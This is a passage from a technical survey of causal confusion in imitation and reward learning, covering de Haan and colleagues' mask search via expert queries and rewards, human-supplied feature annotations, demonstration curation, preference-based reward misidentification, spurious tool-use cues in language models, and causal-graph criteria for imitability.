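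During training, the mask is chosen at random, with all graphs equally likely. The loss is the usual one for behaviour cloning, with cross-entropy for discrete actions and squared error for continuous ones. The network learns to predict the expert's actions from any subset of the features. With many features, most masks never come up in training, so the network has to generalise to them from similar ones.

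de Haan and colleagues also tried a more elaborate version that learns which graphs fit the recording and samples those more often. In a 2018 workshop version of the work, de Haan and colleagues report how well this fit alone identifies the causes. On MountainCar, the true graph came second, behind the graph that uses all three features. It came first once the method also favoured graphs with few causes. On Hopper it ranked 743rd of 16,384. That is well above average, but nowhere near good enough to skip the expert. Once queries were available, the elaborate version helped only with the first few on MountainCar and not at all on Hopper.

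### Getting separate features out of an image

A mask is useful only if each coordinate of X captures one factor of the scene. Pixels do not meet this condition, because the ball in Pong moves across them and hiding any one pixel does not hide the ball. For the Atari games, de Haan and colleagues therefore use a β-VAE, a type of variational autoencoder. An encoder compresses each image into a short list of numbers, and a decoder rebuilds the image from that list. For each number, the encoder outputs a mean and a spread. The training loss is the rebuilding error plus β times a penalty that pushes the numbers towards independent standard normal distributions. This makes each number more likely to capture a separate factor but does not guarantee it. After training, the means serve as the features X.

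The researchers trained the encoder on a mixture of expert and random play so that it would also cover states the expert never visits. It produced 30 numbers per image for Pong and Enduro and 50 for UpNDown. They chose these sizes by eye, as the smallest that still gave good reconstructions. Keeping the encoder fixed while the policy trained lowered the reward somewhat, even on screens without the planted symbol.

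To test whether it matters that features are separate, the researchers returned to MountainCar and applied a fixed random rotation to its three-number state. The rotation loses no information, but each new coordinate blends position, velocity and previous action. For example, rotating only the velocity v and the previous action p by 45 degrees gives the coordinates (v + p)/√2 and (v − p)/√2. A policy given both can recover p, and either one alone is still a blend of v and p. No mask keeps v while removing p, so the correct graph is no longer among the candidates.

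After 20 expert queries, the search reached a reward of −140 with the original features and −165 with the rotated ones. MountainCar deducts one point per step, so the car took about 25 more steps to get up the hill with the rotated features. When the search used 30 runs scored by reward instead of expert queries, the gap was smaller, with rewards of −137 for the original features and −145 for the rotated ones.

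*Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* (2025) argues that a causal model of the policy doesn't need disentangled features, which it says are almost impossible to learn without built-in biases. But its analysis assumes that each dimension of the observation always describes the same graphical or semantic component. This is close to assuming that the features are already separate, so the disagreement is mainly about who has to separate them.

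### Which states to ask about, and how to score the answers

The search itself, Algorithm 1 in the paper, has six steps.

1. At the start of each run, draw a graph at random and let its policy act until the run ends. Collect the states that these runs reach.
2. For each state X, compute the disagreement D(X) = E_G[KL(π_G(X), π_mix(X))]. Here π_mix averages the action probabilities of all the policies, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far one policy's probabilities are from that average.
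3. Ask the expert what to do in the states with the highest disagreement.
4. Draw a graph G with probability proportional to exp⟨w, G⟩. The list w has one weight per feature, all zero at first, and ⟨w, G⟩ is the sum of the weights of the features that G keeps. Score the graph by how well π_G predicts the expert's answers.
5. Fit w to all the scores so far by linear regression, and go back to step 4 for a fixed number of rounds.
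6. Return the most probable graph, which keeps every feature with a positive weight.

The expert's answer can help choose among the policies only in a state where they disagree. Suppose the car is rolling right but has just pushed left. If four of the eight policies give "push right" a probability of 0.9, the other four give it 0.1, and all the remaining probability is on "push left", then D is 0.37. If all eight give "push right" a probability of 0.9, they agree and D is zero.

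The expert is needed only in step 3. The same answers can be used to score any number of graphs, so the later steps need only computing time.

The printed pseudocode is missing a minus sign. It fits w to the loss, which would make graphs with larger errors more probable, so the score has to be the negative loss. The paper's appendix supports this reading, since de Haan and colleagues derive the search there from the log-likelihood of each graph, and for discrete actions the negative cross-entropy is the average log-likelihood of the expert's answers. Their released code covers only the version that uses rewards, but it also supports this reading, because a higher score is better and a feature stays if its weight is positive.

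### The eight graphs of MountainCar

The table shows an example of the scoring, using invented losses. The three digits of each graph stand for position, velocity and previous action, and the true graph is 110.

| Graph | Features kept | Loss on held-out recordings | Loss on the expert's answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | None | 1.00 | 1.10 |
| 100 | Position | 0.85 | 0.90 |
| 010 | Velocity | 0.40 | 0.50 |
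| 110 | Position, velocity | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 001 | Previous action | 0.20 | 1.60 |
| 101 | Position, previous action | 0.15 | 1.30 |
| 011 | Velocity, previous action | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| 111 | All three | 0.05 | 0.70 |

The graph with all three features scores best on the recordings but not on the expert's answers, because those answers come from states where the previous action no longer matches what the expert would do.

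If the search has scored every graph once, a feature's weight is the average score of the four graphs that keep it minus the average score of the four that drop it. The graphs with position have an average loss of 0.75 and those without it 1.05, so position gets a weight of +0.30. By the same calculation, velocity gets +0.65 and the previous action gets −0.50. Keeping the features with positive weights gives 110, the true graph. With the sign as printed, all three weights would change sign and the search would return 001, the worst of the eight graphs.

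With only eight graphs, the regression is unnecessary, since one could pick the graph with the lowest loss in the last column. It becomes useful with more features. For Hopper, it replaces 16,384 separate scores with 14 weights and a constant. In the workshop experiments, de Haan and colleagues found that only the version with regression worked on Hopper.

The search relies on the assumption that each feature adds a fixed amount to the score, whatever else the policy sees. Suppose the previous action lowers the loss by 0.60 when velocity is hidden, because it is a useful stand-in, but raises the loss by 0.20 when velocity is visible. Averaged over the eight graphs, it lowers the loss by 0.20, so its weight is positive and the search keeps it, although the best graph leaves it out. Repeated sampling may correct the mistake, because later rounds favour graphs that include velocity, but it is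 not guaranteed to. De Haan and colleagues defend treating the features as independent because the search ends with a single graph, and independent choices can describe any single graph. That is true, but it does not show that the fitted weights lead to the best graph.

### Query counts on MountainCar and Hopper

De Haan and colleagues report that in both tasks the search found the true causes and improved on the confounded policy within a small number of queries. The plots in the workshop version cover fewer than 20 queries on MountainCar and about 140 on Hopper. Given the same confounded state and that many queries, DAgger got less reward than the search. It needed hundreds of queries on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper to match a policy cloned without the nuisance feature.

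A rough estimate of the information needed explains much of the difference. Identifying one graph among 16,384 takes 14 yes-or-no answers if each answer halves the number of remaining candidates. DAgger has no list of candidates to narrow down and has to use its labels to retrain the whole policy.

The search also beat dropout, a baseline that trains the same network on random masks but deploys it with every feature visible. Choosing a mask therefore improved performance beyond what training on random masks achieved alone.

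The expert queries closed only part of the gap to the policy cloned without the nuisance. The reward-based search ended with higher rewards than the query-based search. Both choose from the same kind of network, so their rewards should be similar if they found the same graph. Either some query runs ended with a different graph, or the networks varied from one training run to the next.

The tasks used in the comparison with DAgger were also unusually favorable to the search. Each had a planted nuisance that a mask could remove, and the recording already contained enough data to train a good policy on the remaining features. If a policy fails because the recording lacks the right situations, DAgger's labels might help, but choosing a different mask won't.

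### Why the queries failed on Atari

Expert queries were ineffective on the three Atari games. De Haan and colleagues believe this is because agreement with the expert is an imperfect proxy for reward. They note in the workshop version that two quite different policies can both be optimal.

Pong shows how this could happen. While the ball is moving away, the paddle can go almost anywhere without losing a point. A policy can therefore score well on agreement by copying the expert's idle movements, while one that returns every ball scores badly because it idles differently. Choosing states by disagreement could make this worse, because policies can differ freely where the action does not matter. The researchers did not test this explanation. The problem could also come from the encoder's features, which the Atari policies depended on, or from the linear score, which had far more chances to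 go wrong with at least 30 features.

The method therefore reduces the number of expert labels needed, but it has other requirements. An expert must be available after the demonstrations are recorded and able to judge the states that causally confused policies reach. Reaching those states means running the policies, which on a real car raises the same safety problem as DAgger. For images, the designer also needs an encoder that separates causes from nuisance variables, and has to check whether it does. De Haan and colleagues describe their tests as simpler, synthetic settings meant to mimic realistic ones.

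### Asking people which features matter

Algorithm 1 infers the relevant features from the expert's actions. People often know why they acted, so a more direct approach is to ask them. In *CIVIL* (Dai, Ramirez Sanchez and colleagues, 2025), people point out the relevant objects while teaching a robot arm. The teacher sticks small printed markers on these objects before a demonstration and names objects aloud during it ("pick up the cup"). Software blacks out everything else in the recorded images, and the policy trains on what is left. Another network learns to extract the same features from ordinary images, so the robot needs neither markers nor speech when it works alone.

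Ten people used the system to teach a robot to put a cup under a coffee machine. Each taught for five minutes with markers and speech and five minutes without. They gave about nine demonstrations with the extra input and eleven without it, and attaching the markers took less than 15 seconds. The researchers then pooled the data and trained each method on about seven minutes of teaching. The robot succeeded in more than 77% of trials with the extra input and about 40% with plain behaviour cloning.

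Markers give the robot exact positions to learn from as well as identifying the relevant objects. The cup always started in the same place, yet the cloned policy failed to pick it up in 48% of trials, compared with 15% for CIVIL, so some of the gain may come from greater precision rather than less confusion. Eight of the ten participants had worked with robots before. Dai and colleagues warn that people may forget an important object or name an irrelevant one.

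The effect of such a mistake depends on how the learner uses the answer. *Masked IRL* (Hwang, Forsey-Smerek and colleagues, 2025) studies inverse reinforcement learning, which infers the reward behind a demonstration instead of copying its actions. A person gives an instruction with each demonstration, such as "stay away from the laptop", and a language model converts the instruction into a mask over 19 numbers that describe the robot and its surroundings.

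| Instruction | Share of kept numbers that were relevant | Share of relevant numbers that were kept |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 79% | 100% |
| Ambiguous ("stay away") | 53% | 91% |
| Ambiguous, then clarified by a language model using the demonstration | 71% | 88% |

A wrong mask can keep an irrelevant number that could mislead the learner, or drop a relevant one that the learner needs. Setting the masked numbers to zero worked poorly with the language model's masks, especially with more demonstrations. Hwang and colleagues instead add random noise to each supposedly irrelevant number and penalise the learner if its estimated reward changes. This penalty is softer than zeroing, so the demonstrations can outweigh a wrong mask. With it, the learner needed up to 4.7 times fewer demonstrations than one that received the instruction but no mask.

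The robot can also ask about a feature it is unsure of instead of waiting for an explanation. In *Asking Smarter Questions*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) first sort a given list of features into those the robot learned well from the demonstrations, those it learned poorly and those that are irrelevant. The robot keeps its estimates for the well-learned features, discards them for the poorly learned ones and assumes that the irrelevant ones have almost no weight. It then names a poorly learned feature, such as its distance from the person, and asks which of two movements handles that feature better.

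Twelve people each answered 80 such questions, ten for each of two tasks under each of four conditions. Correcting the robot's starting estimates and naming the feature each improved the reward it learned, and doing both improved it more. Naming the feature also made the questions easier to answer. On a standard workload questionnaire, physical demand averaged 3.8 for these participants and 31.7 for a separate group who had corrected the robot by moving it by hand. The difference in overall workload, 17.4 against 24.2, was not statistically significant.

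The study gave the robot a correct list of the poorly taught features, so it did not test what happens when the robot asks about the wrong one. Answers to questions that name a feature may also leave out how it trades off against the others. In simulations with one poorly taught feature, the benefit of naming it therefore peaked after a few questions and then declined.

Asking about features can also take many questions. *Learning Contextually-Adaptive Rewards via Calibrated Features* (2025) lets the importance of a feature depend on the situation. Its participants answered 100 questions about each of two features after 50 practice questions. That is more than the number of action queries in the MountainCar experiments, although the two kinds of question provide different information. *GABRIL* uses gaze records instead of questions, but its data took 1,160 minutes of Atari play and 71 minutes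 of driving, all recorded with eye-tracking equipment.

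## Using rewards to choose among candidate causes

Expert queries did not help on the Atari games, probably because a policy can disagree with the expert and still play well. De Haan and colleagues also tested a version of the search that scores each policy by how well it performs the task. This version runs the policy once and records only the return, so it needs no further expert queries.

The policies come from the same network as before, which holds one policy for every mask. Algorithm 2 chooses among them as follows.

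1. Give every feature a weight of zero, which makes all graphs equally likely.
2. Draw a graph G from the current probabilities.
3. Run π_G once and record its return, R_G.
4. Fit the weights to all the returns so far by linear regression, and go back to step 2.
5. After a fixed number of runs, keep the most probable graph.

The probabilities in step 2 are:

p(G) = ∏ᵢ Bernoulli(Gᵢ | σ(wᵢ/τ)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

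This amounts to keeping each feature i independently with probability σ(wᵢ/τ), where the temperature τ controls how strongly the returns influence the choice. The formula follows from the linear model, which predicts a graph's return as ⟨w, G⟩ + b. If the probability of a graph is proportional to exp((⟨w, G⟩ + b)/τ), the exponential splits into one factor per feature, and the constant b cancels.

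In the brake-light example, suppose that hitting the pedestrian lowers the return by 100 points and nothing else affects it. The first four runs happen to try each policy once.

| Features the policy sees | Behaviour | Return |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | Never brakes | −100 |
| Light only | Never brakes | −100 |
| Both | Never brakes | −100 |
| Pedestrian only | Brakes for the pedestrian | 0 |

The policies that see the pedestrian average −50 and the others −100, so the pedestrian gets a weight of +50. The same calculation gives the light a weight of −50. With τ = 25, the search now keeps the pedestrian with probability σ(2) = 0.88 and the light with 0.12. The pedestrian-only graph has a probability of 0.88 × 0.88 = 0.78, up from 0.25. If the fifth run uses this graph and the car again stops in time, the weights move to +57 and −57 and the probability rises to 0.82.

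The paper's pseudocode leaves out τ, which is the same as setting it to 1. With returns as large as these, the search would put almost all the probability on one graph after four runs and stop trying others. The designer therefore has to match τ to the size of the returns.

### Results on the five tasks

On MountainCar and Hopper, the search took tens of runs to approach the reward of a policy cloned without the nuisance feature. De Haan and colleagues found that the final graphs kept the true causes and left out the previous action. The dropout baseline also helped but did much worse than the search. The search needs so few runs because the linear model has few weights to fit.

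On the Atari games, the fixed encoder itself lowers reward somewhat, so the fair baseline is a policy that uses the same encoder on screens without the planted symbol. The search matched this baseline on Pong and UpNDown. On Enduro, it did significantly better than the confounded policy but did not match the baseline. Dropout helped only on UpNDown.

The reward-based search succeeded on the same games where expert queries failed. Both searches used the encoder and the linear score, so neither component can fully explain the failure. The main difference is that the query-based search measured agreement with the expert, while the reward-based search measured performance in the game. This supports the researchers' view that relying on agreement was the problem.

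They also checked which parts of the Pong screen the search had kept. They encoded a frame, randomized the features the search had labelled as nuisances, and decoded the result. The ball and paddles stayed the same, while the planted digit changed or became unreadable. When they used a random mask that hid the same number of features, the ball and paddles changed too. The check covers only a few frames of one game, but it shows that the search had not just found a mask that happened to score well.

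### GAIL, which runs the policy without a given reward

De Haan and colleagues compared the search with generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL). GAIL also runs its policy in the environment, but it makes its own reward by training two networks against each other. The discriminator learns to tell the expert's state-action pairs from the learner's, and the policy learns by reinforcement learning to produce pairs that the discriminator classifies as the expert's.

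The light rule would do badly under this reward. In the 100-frame example, a car that never brakes produces 21 frames with a pedestrian in the road, an unlit indicator and no braking, compared with three in the expert's recording. A good discriminator would assign a probability of 21/24, or 0.875, that such a frame came from the learner, so the policy would get more reward by braking.

The experiments support this reasoning. GAIL's training curves did not differ significantly with and without the nuisance feature, so causal confusion was not a problem for it. But on Hopper it needed about 1,500 runs to match the reward that Algorithm 2 reached in tens of runs, and on the Atari games it never did better than chance. The Atari failure may be due to the implementation, because standard versions of GAIL do not handle discrete actions, which is why the researchers did not try it on MountainCar.

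GAIL's resistance to spurious features also depends on the learner observing the variables the expert acts on. Tagor and colleagues found that ordinary GAIL succeeded in few or none of its runs on tasks with hidden confounders.

### Why not just use reinforcement learning?

Anyone who has a reward could ignore the recordings and train a policy by reinforcement learning. This was possible in the 2019 experiments, because reinforcement learning had produced the experts.

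However, Algorithm 2 needs only one total reward per run, whereas standard reinforcement learning uses a reward at every step. A person could supply that total by watching the run and scoring it. The search also needs few runs, because each policy has already learned how to act from the recordings and the returns are used only to choose which features it should see. GAIL, which trains its policy by reinforcement learning, can need many more runs.

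With a fast simulator and a reliable reward, there may be little reason to search over masks. The search can do no better than the best cloned policy it has to choose from, while reinforcement learning can surpass the expert.

Outside a simulator, the main drawback is the need to run the policies. De Haan and colleagues suggest using rewards in cases such as driving, where it may be impossible to put a human driver into the dangerous situations that a learner creates. But the car still has to enter those situations. At the start of the search, each feature has an even chance of being hidden from the policy, so about half of the first drives would use a policy that gets no information about pedestrians.

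Someone also has to define the reward, and people often choose imitation learning because this is hard. Marking each attempt as a success or failure avoids part of the difficulty, but it may miss anything the marker forgets to check.

### Correlations that survive deployment

Returns can distinguish two features only if policies that rely on them perform differently. Some correlations, such as the one with the brake light, break as soon as the learner takes over because the cue depended on the expert's actions. Another example is the "inertia problem", which Guo and colleagues describe as a driving policy learning from the car's speed that a stopped car stays stopped. If the car never pulls away, it soon earns a low return.

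Other cues are part of the environment, and the learner's actions do not affect them. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) gives the example of CoinRun, a video game in which the coin is always on the right. A policy that runs to the right and one that looks for the coin earn the same return, no matter how many times they are run, until someone moves the coin.

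The source of the returns therefore matters. *Improving Generalization Ability of Robotic Imitation Learning by Resolving Causal Confusion* applies Algorithm 2 to ACT, a policy that predicts a sequence of 100 robot actions at a time. The combined method, Causal-ACT, trains the policy with random masks over its image features. It then runs the policy 50 times under different masks, scores each run by how much of the task the robot completed, and keeps the mask that scores highest under the linear model.

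The simulated robot had to pick up a red cube with one arm and pass it to the other. Six other cubes lay in fixed positions on the table in every demonstration but were absent from the main test. Results are averages over three training runs, with 50 test episodes per run.

| Policy | Success without the six cubes |
|---|---|
| ACT | 23% |
| Causal-ACT with a random mask | 48% |
| Causal-ACT with the chosen mask | 82% |
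| Causal-ACT with every feature visible | 2% |
| ACT trained on scenes with one to six extra cubes | 91% |

With the six cubes present, ACT succeeded in 89% of episodes, so removing objects that had nothing to do with the task nearly ruined it. The chosen mask prevented most of this drop. (The paper's text gives 88% for Causal-ACT without the cubes, but both of its tables give 82%.)

The result is weaker evidence that the search found the causes. The mask has 512 × 15 × 20 = 153,600 entries, and 50 returns cannot determine that many weights. A random mask accounts for 25 of the 59 percentage points gained over ACT. The remaining 34 points suggest that the returns carried useful information, but many other masks might have worked about as well.

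The paper also does not specify whether the six cubes were on the table during the 50 search runs. If they were, a policy could rely on them and still score well, as ACT did. If not, the search runs took place under the test conditions, which were not part of ACT's training.

The last row of the table shows an alternative that needs no reward. Its demonstrations varied the number, position and colour of the extra cubes, with every number from one to six equally common. This broke the correlation in the recordings and gave the highest success rate. When every scene had six extra cubes, the success rate was only 34%, even though their positions and colours varied. The designer therefore has to guess which changes matter, and someone has to record the additional demonstrations.

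### Tracing failures to particular demonstrations

Task outcomes can also show which demonstrations to remove. *CUPID* (Agia, Sinha and colleagues, 2025) trains a policy on all the demonstrations, runs it repeatedly, and scores each run +1 for success or −1 for failure. It then estimates how the expected return would change if training gave a particular demonstration slightly more weight.

The estimate uses influence functions, which approximate the effect of changing the training data without retraining the policy. For each action the robot took, the method estimates whether more weight on the demonstration would have made that action more or less likely. Adding up these influences over a run of H steps gives:

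score = average over runs of (R/H) × (sum of influences on the actions in that run)

Here R is the run's mark. A demonstration gets a low score if it encouraged the actions in failed runs more than those in successful ones. If its influence averages 0.2 per step in a successful run and 0.8 per step in a failed one, its score over the two runs is (0.2 − 0.8)/2 = −0.3, which makes it a candidate for removal.

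Agia and colleagues tested this on a real robot arm that had to take a book from a shelf. The robot had to pull the book out vertically if another book lay on top of it, and horizontally if not. The demonstrations contained both movements equally often, but each movement appeared more often with a particular background colour. The test always used a white background, which had mostly accompanied horizontal pulls in the demonstrations.

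The original policy succeeded in 11 of 25 trials (44%). It often pulled horizontally despite the stacked book, which then fell. Cupid, using 25 runs of this policy, gave low scores to demonstrations of horizontal pulls in front of a white background. After retraining on the curated data, the robot succeeded in 21 of 25 trials (84%). The improvement is large, but its exact size is uncertain with so few trials.

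Demo-SCORE, an earlier and simpler method, uses the same outcomes but did not work here. It trains a classifier to distinguish states in successful runs from states in failed ones. The stacked book was present when the robot failed, so the classifier appears to have associated failure with the book instead of the background. An analysis of task outcomes can therefore suffer from the same confusion as the policy. Cupid avoids this by tracing each bad action to the training examples that made it more likely.

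Unlike Algorithm 2, Cupid doesn't need separate features or a policy for every mask, and it runs only one policy before retraining. It also leaves the background visible to the new policy. Because the test kept the background white, the result shows that the robot now chooses the right movement against white, but not that it ignores the colour.

The method works only if the dataset contains some examples that break the correlation. If no demonstration showed a vertical pull in front of a white background, removing the horizontal pulls could not teach the robot to make a vertical one there. Removing data can also reduce performance, as it did on one simulated benchmark when the researchers removed almost any of the demonstrations.

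As with Algorithm 2, the runs have to expose the failure. In another experiment, the robot had to tuck a box under a shelf-like receptacle, and in two thirds of the demonstrations it slid the box into place. The researchers changed the box's weight distribution so that sliding became unreliable. The original policy always slid the box and always failed. Cupid used these failures to favour demonstrations in which the robot picked the box up first, and success rose to between 84% and 88%. Runs with the original weight distribution would not have shown that those demonstrations were better.

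The estimate also takes about as much computation as training the policy. In simulation, the ranking of demonstrations stabilized after 25 to 50 runs on two tasks and 50 to 100 on a harder task with two robot arms.

### Rewards learned from preferences

When nobody can write down a reward, a network can learn one from people's comparisons of pairs of runs. The usual Bradley–Terry model assumes that a person prefers run B to run A with probability exp(r(B))/(exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))), where r is the total reward of a run. Training adjusts r until it predicts the stated preferences. But the preferred runs can have spurious features too, and if the learned reward depends on them, it may fail to expose a policy that relies on spurious features.

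*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) was the first systematic study of this problem. The researchers used three simulated robot tasks with known true rewards. For each task, a program used the true reward to generate 52,326 preferences. The network's inputs contained all the information required to infer the true reward. The researchers then trained one policy on the learned reward and another on the true one.

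| Task | Learned reward's accuracy on new preferences | Success when trained on the learned reward | Success when trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach a target | 96.6% | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feed a person | 97.6% | 60.3% | 99.0% |
| Scratch an itch | 92.8% | 1.3% | 97.0% |

These failures came from the learned reward, not from poor reinforcement learning. In all three tasks, the worse policy scored higher under the learned reward than the better one. In the reaching task, for example, the worse policy scored 45.0 and the better one 3.4.

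The reaching robot folded its arm and spun, which produced joint speeds far above the usual range. In the training data, high joint speeds were weakly correlated with high true reward. Removing irrelevant features such as joint speeds from the reward network's input improved the robot's performance almost in proportion to the number removed.

That remedy did not work for feeding, because the main error was in how the network used a relevant feature, the spoon's position. Most of the runs had approached the mouth from the front, where a smaller signed difference between spoon and mouth also means a smaller distance. The learned reward kept rising as the difference became negative, so the robot moved the spoon towards the back of the person's head. A mask could not have corrected this, because the network needs the spoon's position.

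Accuracy on held-out preferences also predicted policy quality poorly in other experiments. When Tien and colleagues added realistic noise to the preferences, accuracy stayed high while the policies got much worse. One reward model with 99.5% validation accuracy led to worse behaviour than another with 98.5%.

Missing information in the reward network's inputs was especially damaging. When the network could not observe the food in one version of the feeding task, success fell from 97.3% to 4.0% because the robot brought the spoon to the mouth but spilled the food. A policy trained on the true reward with the same limited observations still succeeded 99.0% of the time. The failure therefore came from the reward network, which could not learn the right reward without observing the food.

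The later paper *Causally Robust Reward Learning from Reason-Augmented Preference Feedback* (Hwang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026) adds reasons to preference feedback to resolve the ambiguity. In its simulated tasks, a robot had to handle the larger of two cubes. The larger cube was red in two tasks and blue in the other two, so colour perfectly predicted the preferred run within each task. The test swapped the colours.

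Their method, ReCouPLe, attaches a reason such as "the cube is larger" to a preference. A language model turns the reason into a vector, ψ, and another network turns each run into a vector, φ. ReCouPLe then splits φ into two parts:

- The part along ψ is (φ·ψ/‖ψ‖²)ψ. Training requires this part to explain the preference.
- The remainder may still affect the reward, but training penalises any difference between the two runs in the reward that comes from it.

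The version that worked best here therefore has to exclude colour from the comparison unless colour lies along the direction of the stated reason.

| Training on camera images | Accuracy for picking, usual colours | Accuracy for picking, colours swapped |
|---|---|---|
| One task, preferences only | 83.3% | 16.7% |
| Four tasks, preferences only | 86.7% | 53.3% |
| Four tasks, preferences and reasons | 98.0% | 96.0% |

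An accuracy of 16.7% is well below chance, which indicates that the first reward model mostly judged by colour. Combining tasks raised accuracy to 53.3% even without reasons, because the large cube was not the same colour in every task. Adding reasons produced the rest of the gain. In a two-task version without camera images, increasing the number of comparisons from 200 to 2,000 per task, with the same correlation, only slightly improved the models without ReCouPLe.

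People may not have to explain every choice. In one experiment without camera images, ReCouPLe reached 78.3% on picking with swapped colours when only a quarter of the preferences came with reasons, compared with 54.0% for standard training on preferences. But a program generated the reasons, and they were always correct. Hwang and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations may be noisy or costly to collect.

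The reward models used to train language models have the same problem. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) notes that features such as response length and style can raise the learned reward without making an answer better. It proposes splitting the internal representation into a part that determines the true reward and a part that does not, and requiring the predicted reward to stay the same when only the second part changes. This resembles choosing a mask, except that the network must also learn the split.

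### Spurious cues for using tools

Even a correct reward may not reveal a spurious feature if relying on that feature doesn't lower the reward during training. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Spurious Tool Use* with a language model that could search the web and run Python code. They trained the model by reinforcement learning instead of imitation, with a reward that depended only on whether the final answer was correct.

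The training set contained 500 factual questions, for which search is useful, and 500 mathematics problems from DeepMath, for which code is useful. In each experiment, the researchers added one irrelevant cue to all the factual questions, then tested the model on mathematics problems with and without that cue. GSM8K is a separate set of school-level mathematics problems.

| Cue | Search rate on DeepMath, with and without the cue | Search rate on GSM8K, with and without the cue |
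|---|---|---|
| Tag resembling a web index entry | 22.6% and 2.7% | 40.1% and 0.9% |
| "Reference" tag | 9.5% and 1.8% | 21.3% and 1.2% |
| Instruction to mark the final answer | 23.4% and 1.7% | 9.5% and 0.0% |

The largest effect was therefore an increase of 39.2 percentage points in needless searches. The reward did not prevent this for two reasons. During training, the cue never appeared on a mathematics problem, so searching whenever it appeared was always appropriate. The model can also ignore the result of an unnecessary search and still answer correctly.

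The habit sometimes hurt accuracy in testing. The model trained with the answer instruction scored 93.4% on GSM8K without the cue and 81.6% with it. A model trained without any cue scored 89.2% in both cases. Rewards from mathematics problems with the cue might have corrected the habit, but the training set had no such problems.

The cue's effect depended on how strongly it correlated with the need to search. When Yang and colleagues used the answer instruction, the cue increased needless searches on DeepMath by 11.7 points if 80% of cued training questions called for a search, but had no effect at 70%. This suggests that a moderate number of counterexamples may be enough to prevent the effect, although each result comes from a single training run.

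In separate experiments, Yang and colleagues added cues related to programming to the mathematics problems. These cues had little effect on the model's use of Python for factual questions, which they attribute to how well the model learned each task. Its validation accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while its accuracy in mathematics hardly changed. They conclude that a model has to become good at using a tool before it can associate a cue with that tool.

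A further test showed that the meaning of the cue also matters. When programming cues accompanied the factual questions, which the model did learn, needless searches rose by at most 3.5 points. The competence explanation fits the results, but it rests on two tasks, one that the model learned and one that it did not. The model, Qwen2.5-7B, is small and old by current standards, and training lasted only 30 steps.

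Yang and colleagues removed the habit by changing the reward. The model earned 1 point for a correct answer and lost 0.5 points for each tool call that another language model judged unnecessary. The search rate on mathematics problems fell to 0.3% or less with every cue, and accuracy did not fall. But these problems never require a search, so a model that had stopped searching altogether would have done equally well on this test.

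The judge has to identify which tool a question requires, much as a human expert would. The additional reward therefore works by adding information that the original reward lacked about the causes of a good decision.

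## Supplying a causal graph

Expert queries and rewards both need something that responds while the learner trains. An engineer who knows how the system works can instead supply that knowledge before training as a causal graph. Elias Bareinboim's group at Columbia University developed this approach for cases where the expert may base its actions on things the learner cannot observe and nobody records the reward.

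*Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) uses the example of learning to drive from drone footage of a highway. The footage shows the cars' positions and speeds, but not the tail light that the human driver watches on the car in front.

In the toy version, every variable is 0 or 1. Z summarises the positions and speeds, L is the tail light, X is the driver's action and Y is the reward. The symbol ⊕ gives 1 if its two inputs differ and 0 otherwise. L = Z ⊕ U, where U is a hidden coin flip, and Y = X ⊕ Z ⊕ L. The driver sees both Z and L and always picks the X that makes Y equal 1.

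A learner that sees only Z cannot do this. Substituting for L gives Y = X ⊕ U, so the learner earns the reward only if its action differs from a coin flip it cannot see, and every policy available to it earns an average reward of 0.5. Behaviour cloning perfectly reproduces the recorded relation between Z and X but earns only half the expert's average reward.

### Imitability

Without recorded rewards, the learner cannot work out which policy earns the most, even with unlimited demonstrations. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask whether any policy is certain to match the expert. They call the expert's performance imitable if there is a policy π, computable from the recorded data, for which

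P(y | do(π)) = P(y) in every model compatible with the graph.

Here P(y) is the distribution of rewards in the expert's runs, and do(π) replaces the expert's decision rule with π. A model is the graph plus a particular choice of functions and probabilities. The condition must hold in every model, so a single counterexample, such as the coin-flip example, is enough to make a graph fail. The learner only has to match the expert, even if the expert performs badly.

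A learner can match the expert's rewards without knowing which actions are good. Suppose the action X affects W, W affects the reward, and no hidden variable confounds either effect. A learner that picks actions at random, with the same frequencies as the expert, then produces the same distribution of W and therefore of rewards.

### The π-backdoor criterion

To decide whether a graph is imitable, one checks the paths that connect the expert's action to the reward other than through the action's own effects. Two rules determine whether a path carries an association:

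- On A → B → C or A ← B → C, the path is open until the policy conditions on B, meaning that it takes B as an input.
- On A → B ← C, the variable B is a collider. The path is closed until the policy conditions on B or on something B affects.

The collider rule is less intuitive. A flat battery and an empty tank are unrelated faults, but either can stop a car from starting. So among cars that won't start, an empty tank is more likely when the battery is good.

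An adjustment set is a set of variables that satisfies the π-backdoor criterion. The learner must be able to observe all of them before acting, and conditioning on them must close every path between X and Y once the arrows leaving X are deleted. Zhang and colleagues prove that the expert is imitable if and only if an adjustment set exists. The imitating policy is then π(x | z) = P(x | z), where z now stands for the values of the adjustment set. This is ordinary behaviour cloning with only those variables as inputs.

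In the drone example, there is no adjustment set because blocking the path X ← L → Y requires conditioning on the tail light L, which is unseen. If the tail light had no direct effect on the reward, conditioning on the positions and speeds would be enough.

A second highway example shows how an additional input can do harm. The drone now also records whether a car in the left lane brakes, W. The tail light no longer affects the reward directly, but it does affect W. Unrecorded weather affects both W and the reward. This creates the path

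X ← tail light → W ← weather → Y.

W is a collider on the path through the weather, so that path is closed as long as the policy ignores the left-lane car. Conditioning on the front car's speed closes the other paths, so that speed alone is an adjustment set. Adding W to the set opens the weather path. In a simulation built on real highway recordings, the policy that used only the front car's speed almost reproduced the expert's reward distribution, with an L1 distance (the total absolute difference between two distributions) of 0.0018. The distance was 0.2937 for the policy that also used W.

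However, the criterion does not exclude every nuisance variable. Suppose the expert in the brake-light example reacts only to whether a pedestrian is present, and the camera shows the pedestrian. Conditioning on the pedestrian closes every path whether or not the policy also sees the light, so both sets of inputs satisfy the criterion. With unlimited data, both give the right policy, which agrees with Spencer and colleagues' argument about visible features. With only 100 frames, a network that sees both the pedestrian and the light can still follow the light. The designer therefore has to choose the smaller set, and the graph helps by showing that the light is unnecessary.

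### Using the recorded frequencies as well

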